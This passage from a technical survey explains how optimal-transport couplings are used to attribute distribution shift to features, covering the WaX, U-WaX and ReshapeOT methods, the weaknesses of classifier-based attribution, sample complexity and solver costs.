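The last two steps adapt layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a neural network's output by passing it back one layer at a time. The formulas are

$$R_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}\,z_{ij}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_{k,l}P_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,\alpha}}\,W_p,\qquad R_f=\sum_{i,j}\frac{|x_{if}-y_{jf}|^{\beta}}{\sum_g|x_{ig}-y_{jg}|^{\beta}}\,R_{ij}.$$

$R_{ij}$ is a pair's share of $W_p$, and $R_f$ is a feature's share. The fractions in each formula add up to 1, so the pairs' shares add up to $W_p$, and so do the features' shares.

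In an example with $p=q=2$, two matched pairs each have half the weight. One pair moves by $(3,4)$, a distance of 5, and the other does not move, so $W_2=\sqrt{0.5\cdot 25}$, or about 3.54. The method attributes all of this distance to the pair that moved. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, feature 1's share is $9/25$ of the distance, or about 1.27, and feature 2's share is $16/25$, or about 2.26.

Larger exponents make the shares more concentrated. With $\beta=1$, the features in this example would get 1.52 and 2.02, and with $\beta=4$ they would get 0.85 and 2.69. The exponent $\alpha$ has the same effect on the pairs' shares. If the second pair moved by a distance of 1, the first pair's share would be 83% of the total with $\alpha=1$ and 96% with $\alpha=2$.

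Naumann and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha=p$ and $\beta$ to the smaller of $q$ and $p+2$. The cap matters when $q$ is large. With $q=\infty$, the first pair moves a distance of 4, and an uncapped $\beta$ would give feature 2 all the credit, although removing feature 2 would still leave a distance of 3. When $\alpha=p$ and $\beta=q$, we can calculate the shares from the gradient of the distance, which standard machine learning software computes in one backward pass.

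For the ordinary $W_2$, the two formulas reduce to one:

$$R_f=\frac{1}{W_2}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(x_{if}-y_{jf})^2.$$

WaX therefore ranks features by their average squared change between partners. The four-point example in the first section divided the cost the same way, and this is also the right way to choose features for Kulinski and Inouye's copying map. The two-layer network adds something new only for other distances.

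The choice of $p$ can considerably change how the distance is divided. In a simulation of a fluid flowing through a bottleneck, the matching stayed roughly the same as $p$ increased, but the points in the bottleneck received larger shares of the distance. When Naumann and colleagues compared red and white wines, the features with the largest shares under $W_1$ differed significantly from those under $W_4$.

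### What freezing the coupling hides

A feature's share of the distance is different from the amount the distance falls when that feature is removed. In the example with the move of $(3,4)$, removing feature 1 lowers $W_2$ by 0.71, and removing feature 2 lowers it by 1.41. These drops add up to 2.12, while the full distance is 3.54. The drops and the shares rank the two features in the same order here, but removing a feature can also change the best matching, and then the two rankings may differ.

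Suppose the training points are $(0,0)$ and $(10,3)$, and the deployment points are $(0,3)$ and $(10,0)$. Each feature has the same values in both datasets, but a high value of feature 1 comes with a high value of feature 2 in training and a low one in deployment. The optimal matching changes only feature 2, by 3 for each point, so WaX assigns the whole distance of 3 to feature 2 and nothing to feature 1, even though removing either feature would reduce the distance to 0.

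The scale of the features determines which one the distance is attributed to. If an analyst divides feature 1 by 10, a move of 10 in that feature becomes a move of 1. That is shorter than a move of 3 in feature 2, so feature 1 receives the whole distance. If the relationship between two features breaks down, it therefore looks like a change in whichever one needs the shorter move.

### The faithfulness test

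Naumann and colleagues tested whether the shares identify the features that matter most to the distance. They removed features in order of their shares and tracked the distance. If the shares are good, the distance falls quickly when the features with the largest shares are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. A larger gap between the two removal orders gives a higher test score.

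The test used six tabular datasets and three other ways to score features. Mean shift compares a feature's average in the two datasets. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and recomputes the distance. The third scores features from the coupling alone, without adjusting to the type of distance. The results for the ordinary $W_2$ were as follows.

| Dataset | WaX | Occlusion | Coupling alone | Mean shift |
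|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Protein levels in mice | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| Musk molecules | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| Robot failures | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Wine | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Breast tumours | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.89 |

The gain over occlusion exceeds 0.01 only on the crime data. On the wine and tumour data, even comparing averages does nearly as well, presumably because the groups differ mostly in their averages.

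The gains are larger for unusual distances. With $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, WaX scored 0.86 on the robot data against 0.53 for occlusion, and 0.57 on the tumour data against 0.25. With $p=10$ and $q=2$, the coupling alone scored −4.39 on the robot data, so its ranking was misleading, while WaX scored 8.16. Occlusion scored slightly higher than WaX on the robot data, at 8.18, and also scored higher on the musk data.

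Naumann and colleagues repeated each comparison on 100 random resamples of the data and found that even small gains over occlusion were often statistically significant. This shows that the gains are consistent on these six datasets, but not that they would carry over to other datasets or matter to an analyst.

The clearer advantage of WaX over occlusion is speed. Occlusion solves a new transport problem for every feature, while WaX solves one in total. On the wine data, which has 12 features, WaX took about 2 seconds, compared with 19 for occlusion. On the musk data, it took 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.94.

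Across resamples, the shares vary a lot when there are many features and few examples, as in the robot data, which have 90 features and groups of only 118 and 65 examples. An analyst can repeat the calculation on resampled data to see whether the ranking of features holds.

This test measures agreement with the distance. A method could score perfectly even if the matching paired the wrong examples, so the test does not show whether the shares describe what really happened.

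### Data with known changes

To test that, Naumann and colleagues used data in which the true pairs are known. Three of the datasets are time series of air quality, household electricity use and appliance energy use. For example, the 7 a.m. readings from many days serve as the training data and the 9 a.m. readings as the deployment data. Each 7 a.m. reading's true partner is the 9 a.m. reading from the same day, so the average squared change in each feature is known.

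The experimenters withheld these pairs from WaX by splitting the days at random and taking the early readings from one part and the late readings from the other. They compared the estimated shares with the true changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

The fourth dataset consists of microscope images of tissue. The same patches appear with different stains, so the true pairs are again known. The features are embeddings from three neural networks for pathology, with 512 to 1,024 numbers per image.

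The table gives the range of average scores over delays of one to six hours, or over the three networks for the tissue images. "Equal weights" means giving every feature the same share.

| Data | Features | Equal weights | Mean shift | Classifier (squared weights) | WaX, exact coupling | WaX, fully smoothed coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 9 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.80–0.91 |
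| Electricity | 7 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Appliances | 25 | 0.38–0.65 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.06–0.26 | 0.51–0.81 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Tissue images | 512–1,024 | 0.43–0.83 | 0.77–0.96 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.93 |

Equal weights score 0.95 even when one of two features changes twice as much as the other, so comparing a score with that of equal weights is more informative than the score alone.

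WaX with the exact coupling clearly beats equal weights on the appliance and tissue data. The tissue result is nearly perfect, but those data also suit a matching best, because every patch actually changed from one stain to another. On the air-quality data, the gain over equal weights is between 0.02 and 0.08.

On the electricity data, the exact coupling was less accurate at all six delays than equal weights, which treat every feature as equally responsible and need no transport calculation. At a delay of four hours, for example, the exact coupling scored 0.87 and equal weights scored 0.94.

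The paper describes WaX as ranking first throughout, which is true only if the version with the fully smoothed coupling counts as WaX. That version matches every training example equally with every deployment example, so it doesn't choose partners. A feature's average squared difference is then the sum of its variances in the two datasets plus the squared difference of its averages. The experimenters had rescaled the features to equal variance over the whole dataset, so the features often get nearly equal weights. The fully smoothed version did best on the electricity data, but worse than the exact coupling on the other three datasets.

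A likely reason is that a household's electricity use in one hour is a weak predictor of its use a few hours later. The true pairs would then look much like random pairs, while optimal transport matches unusually similar points and so understates the change, in some features more than others. An operator without the true pairs cannot tell from the distance alone which of the two couplings to use.

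### Why a classifier can point to the wrong features

The table includes a competing method, which trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and treats the features the classifier relies on as the ones that changed. The version tested used logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each feature a weight. On every time series, it scored lower than giving all features equal weight.

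A classifier trained to tell old data from new can give as much weight to a feature that hasn't changed as to one that has. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side, and the first develops a fault that makes it read 2 degrees too high. Neither reading alone is much use for telling old data from new, because the weather varies by far more than 2 degrees. But the difference between the readings was 0 before the fault and is 2 afterwards, so the best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first. It therefore gives the two thermometers weights of equal size, and an analyst who went by the weights would conclude that both had changed.

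The second thermometer is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the answer but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. The example follows one in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They derive the weights for the more general case where the two features have noise with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and only feature 1 differs between the classes. The ratio of the best classifier's weights is

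$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With no correlation, feature 2 gets no weight, so the classifier correctly identifies feature 1 as the one that changed. With $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, the ratio is −1.01, so the unchanged feature gets slightly more weight than the one that changed. The classifier in Naumann's toy dataset made the same kind of mistake, since its gradient had a vertical component although the data moved only horizontally.

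WaX handles the thermometers correctly if the weather was similar in both periods. Optimal transport then matches each old pair of readings with a new pair in which only the first reading is different, by being 2 degrees higher. The first thermometer gets the whole distance of 2, and the second gets 0.

The 2024 paper *Explainable AI needs formalization*, which is about explaining trained models, describes a proof that LRP applied to a linear model returns the model's weights, so LRP has the same problem as the weights. WaX applies LRP's rules to a distance instead, which has no learned weights that could be misleading.

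One way to repair the classifier's scores is to multiply each weight by the change in that feature's average. This gives the second thermometer 0, as it should. But if the second thermometer also starts to read 1 degree too high, the difference between the two goes from 0 to 1. The weights are still 1 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1, although both readings rose. WaX gives them shares of 1.79 and 0.45. In the experiments, this version of the classifier scored between 0.10 and 0.47 on the time series.

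Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, propose another repair, replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In Wilming and colleagues' example, this gives the suppressor a score of exactly 0. Naumann and colleagues did not include this repair in their comparison, but it would probably not have changed the outcome. For the best linear classifier in this example, the corrected scores are proportional to the differences in averages, and the mean shift was already one of the baselines. Like the mean shift, these scores miss changes in a feature's spread.

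The comparison is also limited to linear classifiers. None of the tests above includes the approach of Babbar and colleagues, who draw importance scores from many well-performing models instead of one.

Classifiers do have an advantage over the Wasserstein distance when a change is small but consistent. Suppose a very stable sensor moves from 10.0 to 10.1 while other features fluctuate widely. A classifier can separate the old and new data perfectly using that sensor alone. But the sensor's change adds only 0.01 to the squared Wasserstein distance, which can be less than the other features add through sampling noise. Rescaling each feature reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it.

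### Removing shifted features from photographs

To relate the shares to a classifier's accuracy, Naumann and colleagues used Office-Caltech, a benchmark of photographs from four collections (Amazon, Caltech, DSLR and Webcam) that show the same ten kinds of object. Training on one collection and testing on another gives twelve pairs. They computed embeddings with six pretrained neural networks and removed the features with the highest WaX shares. They then gave each test photograph the label of the nearest training photograph and counted how often the label was right.

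Removing the highest-scoring features immediately raised the average accuracy over the twelve pairs. This is probably because these features mostly reflect differences between the collections, such as the camera or background, so removing them brings photographs of the same kind of object closer together.

*Feature Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* (Gautheron, Redko and Lartizien, 2018) introduces FeatureOT, a method that matches features with features instead of examples with examples. Keeping only the 512 features, out of 4,096, that were most similar between collections raised average accuracy from 74.4% to 79.2%. Keeping the least similar features made accuracy worse.

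In the newer experiment, WaX reached its highest accuracy on the original embeddings, where it beat FeatureOT. FeatureOT came closer when the experimenters first rescaled each collection separately, which removes many of the differences. The gap between the two methods also grew with the proportion of zeros in the embeddings. To do well on the original embeddings, WaX needed an additional setting that puts less emphasis on high-variance features. When this setting was too low, WaX missed some of the features that should have been removed.

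Naumann and colleagues compare the methods partly by the highest accuracy each reached at any stage of feature removal. Finding that stage requires test labels, so a team without them could rank the features but would have to guess how many to remove.

Nearest-neighbour classification is also an especially favourable test, because it uses every feature and relies on the same kind of distance as the matching. A trained network may already ignore a feature that differs between collections, in which case removing it brings no benefit. The network may also depend on a shifted feature, and removing that feature could do more harm than the shift.

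### Shares for combinations of features

Single features often mean little, especially in embeddings, so an extension called U-WaX divides $W_2$ among directions, each a weighted combination of features. Rotating the axes does not change Euclidean distances, so squared distances are still sums of squared movements along the new axes, and the shares still add up to $W_2$.

Suppose one matched pair moves by $(3,4)$ and another, with the same weight, by $(4,-3)$. Each pair moves 5 units, in perpendicular directions. $W_2$ is 5, and each feature gets a share of 2.5, which suggests a single shift affecting both features equally. U-WaX can separate the two directions.

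It does this by looking for directions in which the movements are large, with a setting $r$ that controls how much weight the largest movements get. With $r=2$, it finds the directions with the largest average squared movement. In this example all directions tie, so $r=2$ can't pick out the true ones. With $r=4$, a direction scores higher if a few pairs move a long way along it, and the two true directions score highest.

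Naumann and colleagues applied this to abalone, a kind of sea snail, using data on animals of different ages to simulate one group measured twice, a year apart. Ordinary WaX attributed part of the change to every feature. U-WaX with three directions separated growth in length, diameter and height from growth in weight, which fits the fact that the same increase in length adds more weight to a large animal than to a small one. Kulinski and Inouye's cluster method separated groups of animals but not these groups of features. The paper presents this as an illustration, since the true changes are unknown.

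The other case compares two collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The features are embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and words in the same space, so the researchers could look for the words closest to each direction. The main direction accounted for about 26% of the distance. Its closest words included "actresses" at one end and "congressman" and "grandfather" at the other, and the matched photographs showed that Labeled Faces in the Wild contains fewer young women. With 100 directions, which together accounted for 84% of the distance, the researchers also found narrower differences, such as glasses, tennis equipment and photographs with more than one person.

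As with the hospital's flu admissions, these differences are in who is in each collection, but describing them is still useful for choosing training data. Naumann and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained only on photographs of single faces might fail on photographs with several faces, but they did not test this.

### The deployed model plays no part

None of these calculations uses a deployed model's predictions. In the earlier examples, WaX would attribute the whole distance to the harmless unused feature, and it would give every feature a share of 0 if every label were flipped.

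An engineer who knows which features a model uses can ignore the others, even if they account for a large share of the Wasserstein distance. But engineers can seldom tell by inspection which features a neural network with hundreds of inputs relies on, and a feature with a small share can still cause serious errors if the model is very sensitive to it.

Naumann and colleagues state that WaX explains the Wasserstein distance, not the real process behind the shift, so a wrong matching gives features the wrong shares. *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few known pairs can improve the matching. Even with a perfect matching, WaX would divide up the movement of the data, whereas the method of Decker and colleagues uses the coupling to divide up the model's loss.

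## How far a coupling can be trusted, and what it costs to compute

Kulinski and Inouye's maps and the WaX shares can be no more accurate than the least-cost coupling they start from, and neither method indicates when that coupling matches the wrong examples.

### What a least-cost matching assumes

If A had really become D and B had become C in the four-point example, each point would have moved by 3 in feature 1 and by 2 in feature 2. Feature 1 would then account for 9/13 of the squared movement, about 69%, but the coupling would still attribute none of the movement to it. No calculation on the two datasets can distinguish this history from the least-cost one, even with a million copies of each point.

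*Statistical optimal transport* proves that, for the squared Euclidean cost and a training distribution with a density, a transport map is optimal exactly when it is the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Adding a constant to every example meets this condition, and so does stretching a feature. Given enough data, optimal transport can therefore recover the change when a sensor starts to read 3 units or 10% too high.

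With a single feature, the condition means that examples keep their order, so the largest training value is matched to the largest deployment value. If a price change turned the lightest users of a service into the heaviest, optimal transport would match users incorrectly at any sample size. Rotations also fail the condition, because a linear map $x\mapsto Ax$ is the gradient of a convex function only if $A$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix of a rotation is not symmetric unless the rotation is a half turn, and a half turn has negative eigenvalues.

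### Learning the ground cost from tracked examples

The way out is to bring in information from outside the two datasets. Sometimes an operator knows what became of a few examples, because some customers appear in both periods or because a hospital scanned a few patients on both the old machine and the new one. Naumann and colleagues use such pairs to change the ground cost, in a method they call ReshapeOT. Write $(\tilde x_k,\tilde y_k)$ for the $K$ known pairs. The method averages their movements into a matrix,

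$$\Sigma=\frac1K\sum_{k}(\tilde x_k-\tilde y_k)(\tilde x_k-\tilde y_k)^\top,$$

and replaces the Euclidean distance with

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ sets how strongly the known pairs affect the distance. With $\eta=0$ the distance is Euclidean. As $\eta$ grows, the cost falls for moves in the directions of the known pairs and stays the same for moves at right angles to all of them. An ordinary solver then finds the best coupling under the new cost. Naumann and colleagues set $\eta=\alpha/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ so that the effect of the strength $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the units of the data.

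One known pair can reverse an explanation. In the earlier example, the training points are $(0,0)$ and $(10,3)$ and the deployment points are $(0,3)$ and $(10,0)$. The least-cost coupling changes only feature 2, at a cost of 9 per point, because changing only feature 1 would cost 100 per point. Suppose the operator knows that $(0,0)$ became $(10,0)$. The matrix $\Sigma$ then has 100 in the entry for feature 1 and zeros elsewhere. With $\alpha=100$, squared distances along feature 1 shrink by a factor of 101, so the move of 10 costs 0.99 and the coupling changes only feature 1.

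However, the formula cannot recover the true pairing in the four-point example. For any cost of the form $(x-y)^\top M(x-y)$, matching A with D and B with C costs $18M_{11}$ more in total than the straight pairing, where $M_{11}$ is the entry of $M$ for feature 1. This entry is always positive, so the straight pairing costs less even if the operator knows both true pairs. Naumann and colleagues also offer a nonlinear version, which measures distance through a kernel and can assign low cost to different directions in different places. That version does recover the crossed pairing if both pairs are known and $\eta$ is large enough.

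### How well it works

Naumann and colleagues tested the nonlinear version on data where the true pairs are known. Two of the datasets are the air-quality and appliance series from the WaX experiments, with delays of one to six hours. The air-quality data have 9 features and typically 368 examples in each distribution, and the appliance data have 24 features and 133 examples. They gave ReshapeOT five randomly chosen true pairs.

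The third dataset, two moons, is synthetic. Its two classes are interleaved crescents of 150 points each, and the deployment data are the same points rotated by up to 90 degrees. Here the method received 40 known pairs. The score is the average distance between an example's true partner and the partner the coupling predicts, so lower is better. If a coupling splits an example over several partners, the prediction is their weighted average.

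| Test | Exact coupling | Sinkhorn coupling | ReshapeOT | ReshapeOT, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 1 hour | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Air quality, 6 hours | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Appliances, 1 hour | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Appliances, 6 hours | 1.82 | 2.31 | 1.27 | 1.86 |
| Two moons, 10° | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Two moons, 90° | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

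For the last column, the experimenters kept the same known examples but linked them at random. Most of the gain disappeared, so the method uses the links themselves.

The two-moons result fits the theory. After a large rotation, the end of one crescent lies close to the other crescent, so the optimal coupling matches some points to the wrong class. The linear version of ReshapeOT reduced the error at 90 degrees only to 1.06, as expected, because no linear change of coordinates can make a 90-degree rotation symmetric. The nonlinear version nearly solved the problem, but it used 40 pairs, a large share of the 300 points.

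On the time series, one known pair reduced the error at a one-hour delay from 0.45 to 0.34 on air quality and from 0.26 to 0.20 on appliances, compared with using the kernel without any pairs. At six hours the gain was only 4% on air quality and 7% on appliances. Twenty pairs reduced the one-hour errors to 0.13 on air quality and 0.01 on appliances, though twenty pairs are about a seventh of the appliance data.

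Better matching also gave better feature attribution. Naumann and colleagues used the reshaped cost to find the coupling, then computed WaX shares with the ordinary squared distance. On air quality, the cosine similarity between these shares and the true changes was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for the exact coupling. On appliances, it was 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.69 to 0.79.

An analyst with five true pairs could skip transport and average the squared change in each feature over those pairs. The published results don't include this comparison, so it is unclear how much the coupling adds.

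The choice of settings also favours the method. Naumann and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the kernel width by scoring many values against the true partners. An operator would have only the few known pairs to choose them with, and the paper warns that the nonlinear version needs precise tuning.

Their last test used weekly positions of birds tracked during autumn migration in North America. The experimenters hid the links between 2,266 positions in one week and 2,266 in the next, and gave ReshapeOT the routes of four birds, 47 known moves in all. The ordinary coupling sent many birds east or west, which makes no sense for birds that mostly fly south. The reshaped coupling ran mainly north to south. The paper shows this on a map without an error figure, although the tracking data included the true links. The experimenters also picked the four routes by hand to be representative. If an operator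 happened to track four unusual customers, the method would learn the wrong directions.

Known pairs do not help when only the mix of cases changes, as with the hospital's flu admissions, because pairs from returning patients would describe a different process.

### How many examples a distance needs

Even if the least-cost assumption holds, an analyst has only samples, not the full distributions. *Statistical optimal transport* shows that the expected $W_1$ between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with one feature, but only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $d\ge3$ features. The book also proves that no method can achieve a faster rate from the same sample for every distribution.

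The reason is that high-dimensional space is very large. If every feature is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the space is divided into $2n$ equal cubes, a sample of $n$ points leaves at least $n$ cubes empty. When the data are spread evenly, at least half of the weight therefore lies in empty cubes, and most of that weight has to travel a distance that shrinks no faster than the side of a cube, $(2n)^{-1/d}$. With 50 features and a million examples, the side is still about three quarters of each feature's full range.

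Halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about $10^{15}$ times as much for $d=50$. Far less data is needed in two cases. If the two distributions are clearly different, the error in $W_2$ shrinks like $n^{-2/d}$. If the distribution has a smooth density, an estimator that uses the smoothness is more accurate than the raw sample. The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error.

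| Features | General case | $W_2$, clearly different distributions | $W_1$, density with one derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 64 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1,024 | About 2,000 |
| 50 | About $10^{15}$ | About 34 million | About 67 million |

The last column uses the exponent that Cao and colleagues use for transport maps between smooth densities. Tabular data often fail this smoothness condition because categorical features and features that are mostly zeros have no density.

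A distance computed from samples can be far from zero even when nothing has shifted. Suppose the data have 50 independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and two samples of 10,000 examples are drawn from this distribution. An example's nearest neighbour in the other sample is typically more than 6 units away, so the measured $W_2$ exceeds 6, although the true distance is 0. If one feature then rises by 1, the true $W_2$ is 1, and WaX should attribute all of it to that feature. Computed from the samples, that feature's share is only about 4%, because chance differences in the other 49 features account for nearly all of the measured distance.

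This also makes the Wasserstein distance poorly suited to detecting shift. *Statistical optimal transport* points out that a test based on $W_1$ has little power against any one kind of difference because it is meant to detect every kind, while a simple test on averages detects a change in the average very well but detects nothing else. An operator can run a targeted test to decide whether something has changed, and use the coupling to describe how.

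Real data usually vary in fewer directions than the worst case assumes. The error falls with more data at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary. If 768-dimensional embeddings lie on a five-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 32 times the data, regardless of the embedding's length. For the distance between two distributions, the rate depends on the smaller of their intrinsic dimensions.

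Two distributions over high-dimensional data may also differ in only a few directions, as when one sensor in a network of 50 fails. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that under this assumption the number of samples needed to estimate the Wasserstein distance no longer grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. But the estimator has to find those directions, and they conjecture that any fast algorithm would still need exponentially many samples.

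### Sinkhorn, slicing and mini-batches

Sinkhorn regularization changes the problem by adding a penalty for couplings that concentrate on few pairs:

$$\min_P\ \sum_{i,j}c(x_i,y_j)P_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{a_ib_j}.$$

The solution has the form $P_{ij}=a_ib_j\,e^{(f_i+g_j-c(x_i,y_j))/\varepsilon}$, with one number $f_i$ for each training example and one number $g_j$ for each deployment example. The algorithm adjusts the $f_i$ so that every row has the right total, then the $g_j$ so that every column does, and repeats until all the totals are correct. The coupling is close to the exact one when $\varepsilon$ is very small and becomes the fully smoothed coupling from the WaX experiments when $\varepsilon$ is very large.

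In the four-point example, symmetry makes the weight on the pair A–D equal to $e^{-9/\varepsilon}$ times the weight on A–C. With $\varepsilon=1$, almost no weight crosses. With $\varepsilon=9$, 27% of the weight crosses, and the average squared change in feature 1 is $0.27\times9$, or about 2.4, although the exact coupling does not change that feature. Feature 1 would then receive 38% of the credit. The predicted partner of A also moves from C to a point 27% of the way to D, so smoothing pulls all the predictions towards the middle.

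That explains why Sinkhorn did worse than the exact coupling on the time series in the table above, where each example has exactly one partner. At a one-hour delay on the appliance data, its error was seven times that of the exact coupling. The same averaging can help with other tasks. On the two moons at 40 degrees, Naumann and colleagues moved the labelled training points along each coupling and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier's error was 15% with the exact coupling and 0.03% with Sinkhorn, because the jumps to the wrong crescent averaged out. But at 90 degrees, Sinkhorn's error was 36%, against 6% for ReshapeOT. Sinkhorn also gave better feature shares than the exact coupling on the appliance data, and worse ones on the air quality data.

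At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the error in estimating the regularized cost shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, though with a constant that grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ falls. An analyst who wants the ordinary distance has to reduce $\varepsilon$ as the target error shrinks, which removes this statistical benefit. According to *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020), estimating the squared $W_2$ to within $\delta$ this way when $d>4$ takes about $\delta^{-d/2}$ examples and $\delta^{-(d+2)}$ steps of computation.

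Smoothing also makes the transport cost between a dataset and itself greater than zero. With $\varepsilon=9$, the cost is 2.4 from A to itself and 2.4 from B to itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each dataset's regularized cost to itself. In the four-point example, the divergence is exactly 4, the true squared distance. The correction doesn't change the coupling, which still sends 27% of the weight to the wrong partner.

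The sliced Wasserstein distance averages over one-dimensional projections, as the s-OTDD does. Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the number of features. It equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect a change from $(0,0)$ and $(10,3)$ to $(0,3)$ and $(10,0)$, even though each feature keeps the same values. But each projection has its own matching, so the distance doesn't give each example the single partner that WaX and k-cluster maps need. A shift in one feature also produces a smaller distance when there are more features. If every example moves by 3 in one of $d$ features, the sliced version of $W_2$ is $3/\sqrt d$, or 0.42 with 50 features.

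Another shortcut is to solve many small problems on random batches and average the results, as DeepJDOT does during training. The average of the batch couplings is a valid coupling for the full data, so its cost is at least the true minimum and usually higher. With batches of one point from each side, each training point is matched equally often with each deployment point. The average cost in the four-point example is then 8.5 instead of 4, and the cost between the training data and itself is 4.5 instead of 0. Larger batches reduce this bias, but slowly if there are many features. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that in high dimensions mini-batch estimates are useless as measures of the true distance. A batch estimate may still serve as a training signal, but an operator shouldn't report it as the size of a shift.

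### Time and memory

Sinkhorn's run time grows roughly as $n^2$ at a fixed accuracy, compared with $n^3$ for exact solvers. But its usual form stores the transport cost of every possible pair, so memory often becomes the limit before run time does.

| Examples on each side | Cost matrix, single precision | Cost matrix, double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 50,000 | 10 GB | 20 GB |
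| 262,144 | 275 GB | 550 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 GB | 8,000 GB |

*GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) compares the 550 GB figure with the 80 GB of memory on a typical server graphics processor.

Filling this matrix takes less computation with embeddings than with raw inputs, but its size stays the same because it depends only on the number of examples. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a common image network reduces it to 2,048. The larger benefit is that embeddings give a better ground cost than raw pixels. The drawbacks are that the analyst loses named features and the matching misses any change that the network ignores.

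Halmos, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Refinement*, avoid storing the full coupling matrix. Their method splits each dataset in half so that each training example and its best partner fall in corresponding halves, then keeps splitting each pair of halves the same way until every group contains one example. Memory grows in proportion to $n$, and running time grows only slightly faster than that. On synthetic data with two features, the method matched two sets of 1,048,576 points, while the standard Sinkhorn program they tested handled at most 16,384 points per set. On mouse embryo data small enough for both methods, its transport cost was 21.81, compared with 21.91 for Sinkhorn.

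The method's guarantee holds only if the program finds the best split each time, and the programs in use do not always find it. The two datasets must also be the same size, so an analyst with 1,000,000 training examples and 50,000 deployment examples would have to discard most of the training examples.

Other recent solvers keep Sinkhorn and speed it up. *FlashSinkhorn* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the costs in small tiles as needed instead of storing the cost matrix, and it ran up to 32 times faster than earlier programs that also avoid storage. *cuRegOT* (2026) uses Newton-type steps to reduce the number of iterations. All these programs still compute the cost of every pair in every iteration.

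*FlashSinkhorn 2* (Ye, Lim and colleagues, 2026) skips pairs of points that are too far apart to matter. It matched 134 million particles with 134 million others in under two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. The method works only with up to three features, because the number of points within a given distance of each example grows exponentially with the number of features, leaving few pairs to skip. It can't handle customer records with 20 columns, for example.

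The particles came from a simulation of the universe that also records where each one started, so the coupling can be checked against their true movements. Its estimates of how far the particles had moved had 35.7% less error than assuming that none had moved. Part of the remaining error comes from smoothing, and part comes from the transport cost, which doesn't account for particles that leave one side of the simulated box and re-enter on the other. Even with 134 million examples and only three features, the coupling was not close to the true movements.

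Monitoring rarely requires solving very large transport problems. With 50 features, going from 10,000 examples to a million reduces the worst-case sampling error by only 9%. A problem with 10,000 random examples from each dataset fits easily on a laptop and is small enough to solve many times. A large solver is worth using when every example must be matched, or when the shift affects a group so rare that a sample would miss it.

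### Checks before acting on a coupling

The first thing to check is whether the solver finished. A coupling's row and column sums must equal the weights of the examples, but a Sinkhorn solver that stops early returns a table whose sums do not match. Ye and colleagues found that GeomLoss, a widely used multiscale solver, met their tolerance on only 10 of 32 test problems. Checking the sums takes one pass over the table.

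A null comparison shows how large a distance can be when nothing has changed. The analyst draws two separate random samples from the training data, computes the distance between them, and repeats this perhaps 99 times. If the distance between the training and deployment data is larger than all 99, chance is an unlikely explanation. Every sample must be the same size, because smaller samples give larger distances. With 20,000 training and 5,000 deployment examples, each null comparison should use two separate sets of 5,000 training examples, and the real comparison should use 5,000 examples from each dataset.

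Halmos and colleagues incidentally ran such a comparison to show that their method scales. They randomly split embeddings of 1.28 million photographs into two halves and obtained a cost of 18.97 between them. A cost of 19 between training and deployment photographs, in the same embedding and at the same sample size, would therefore not be evidence of a shift.

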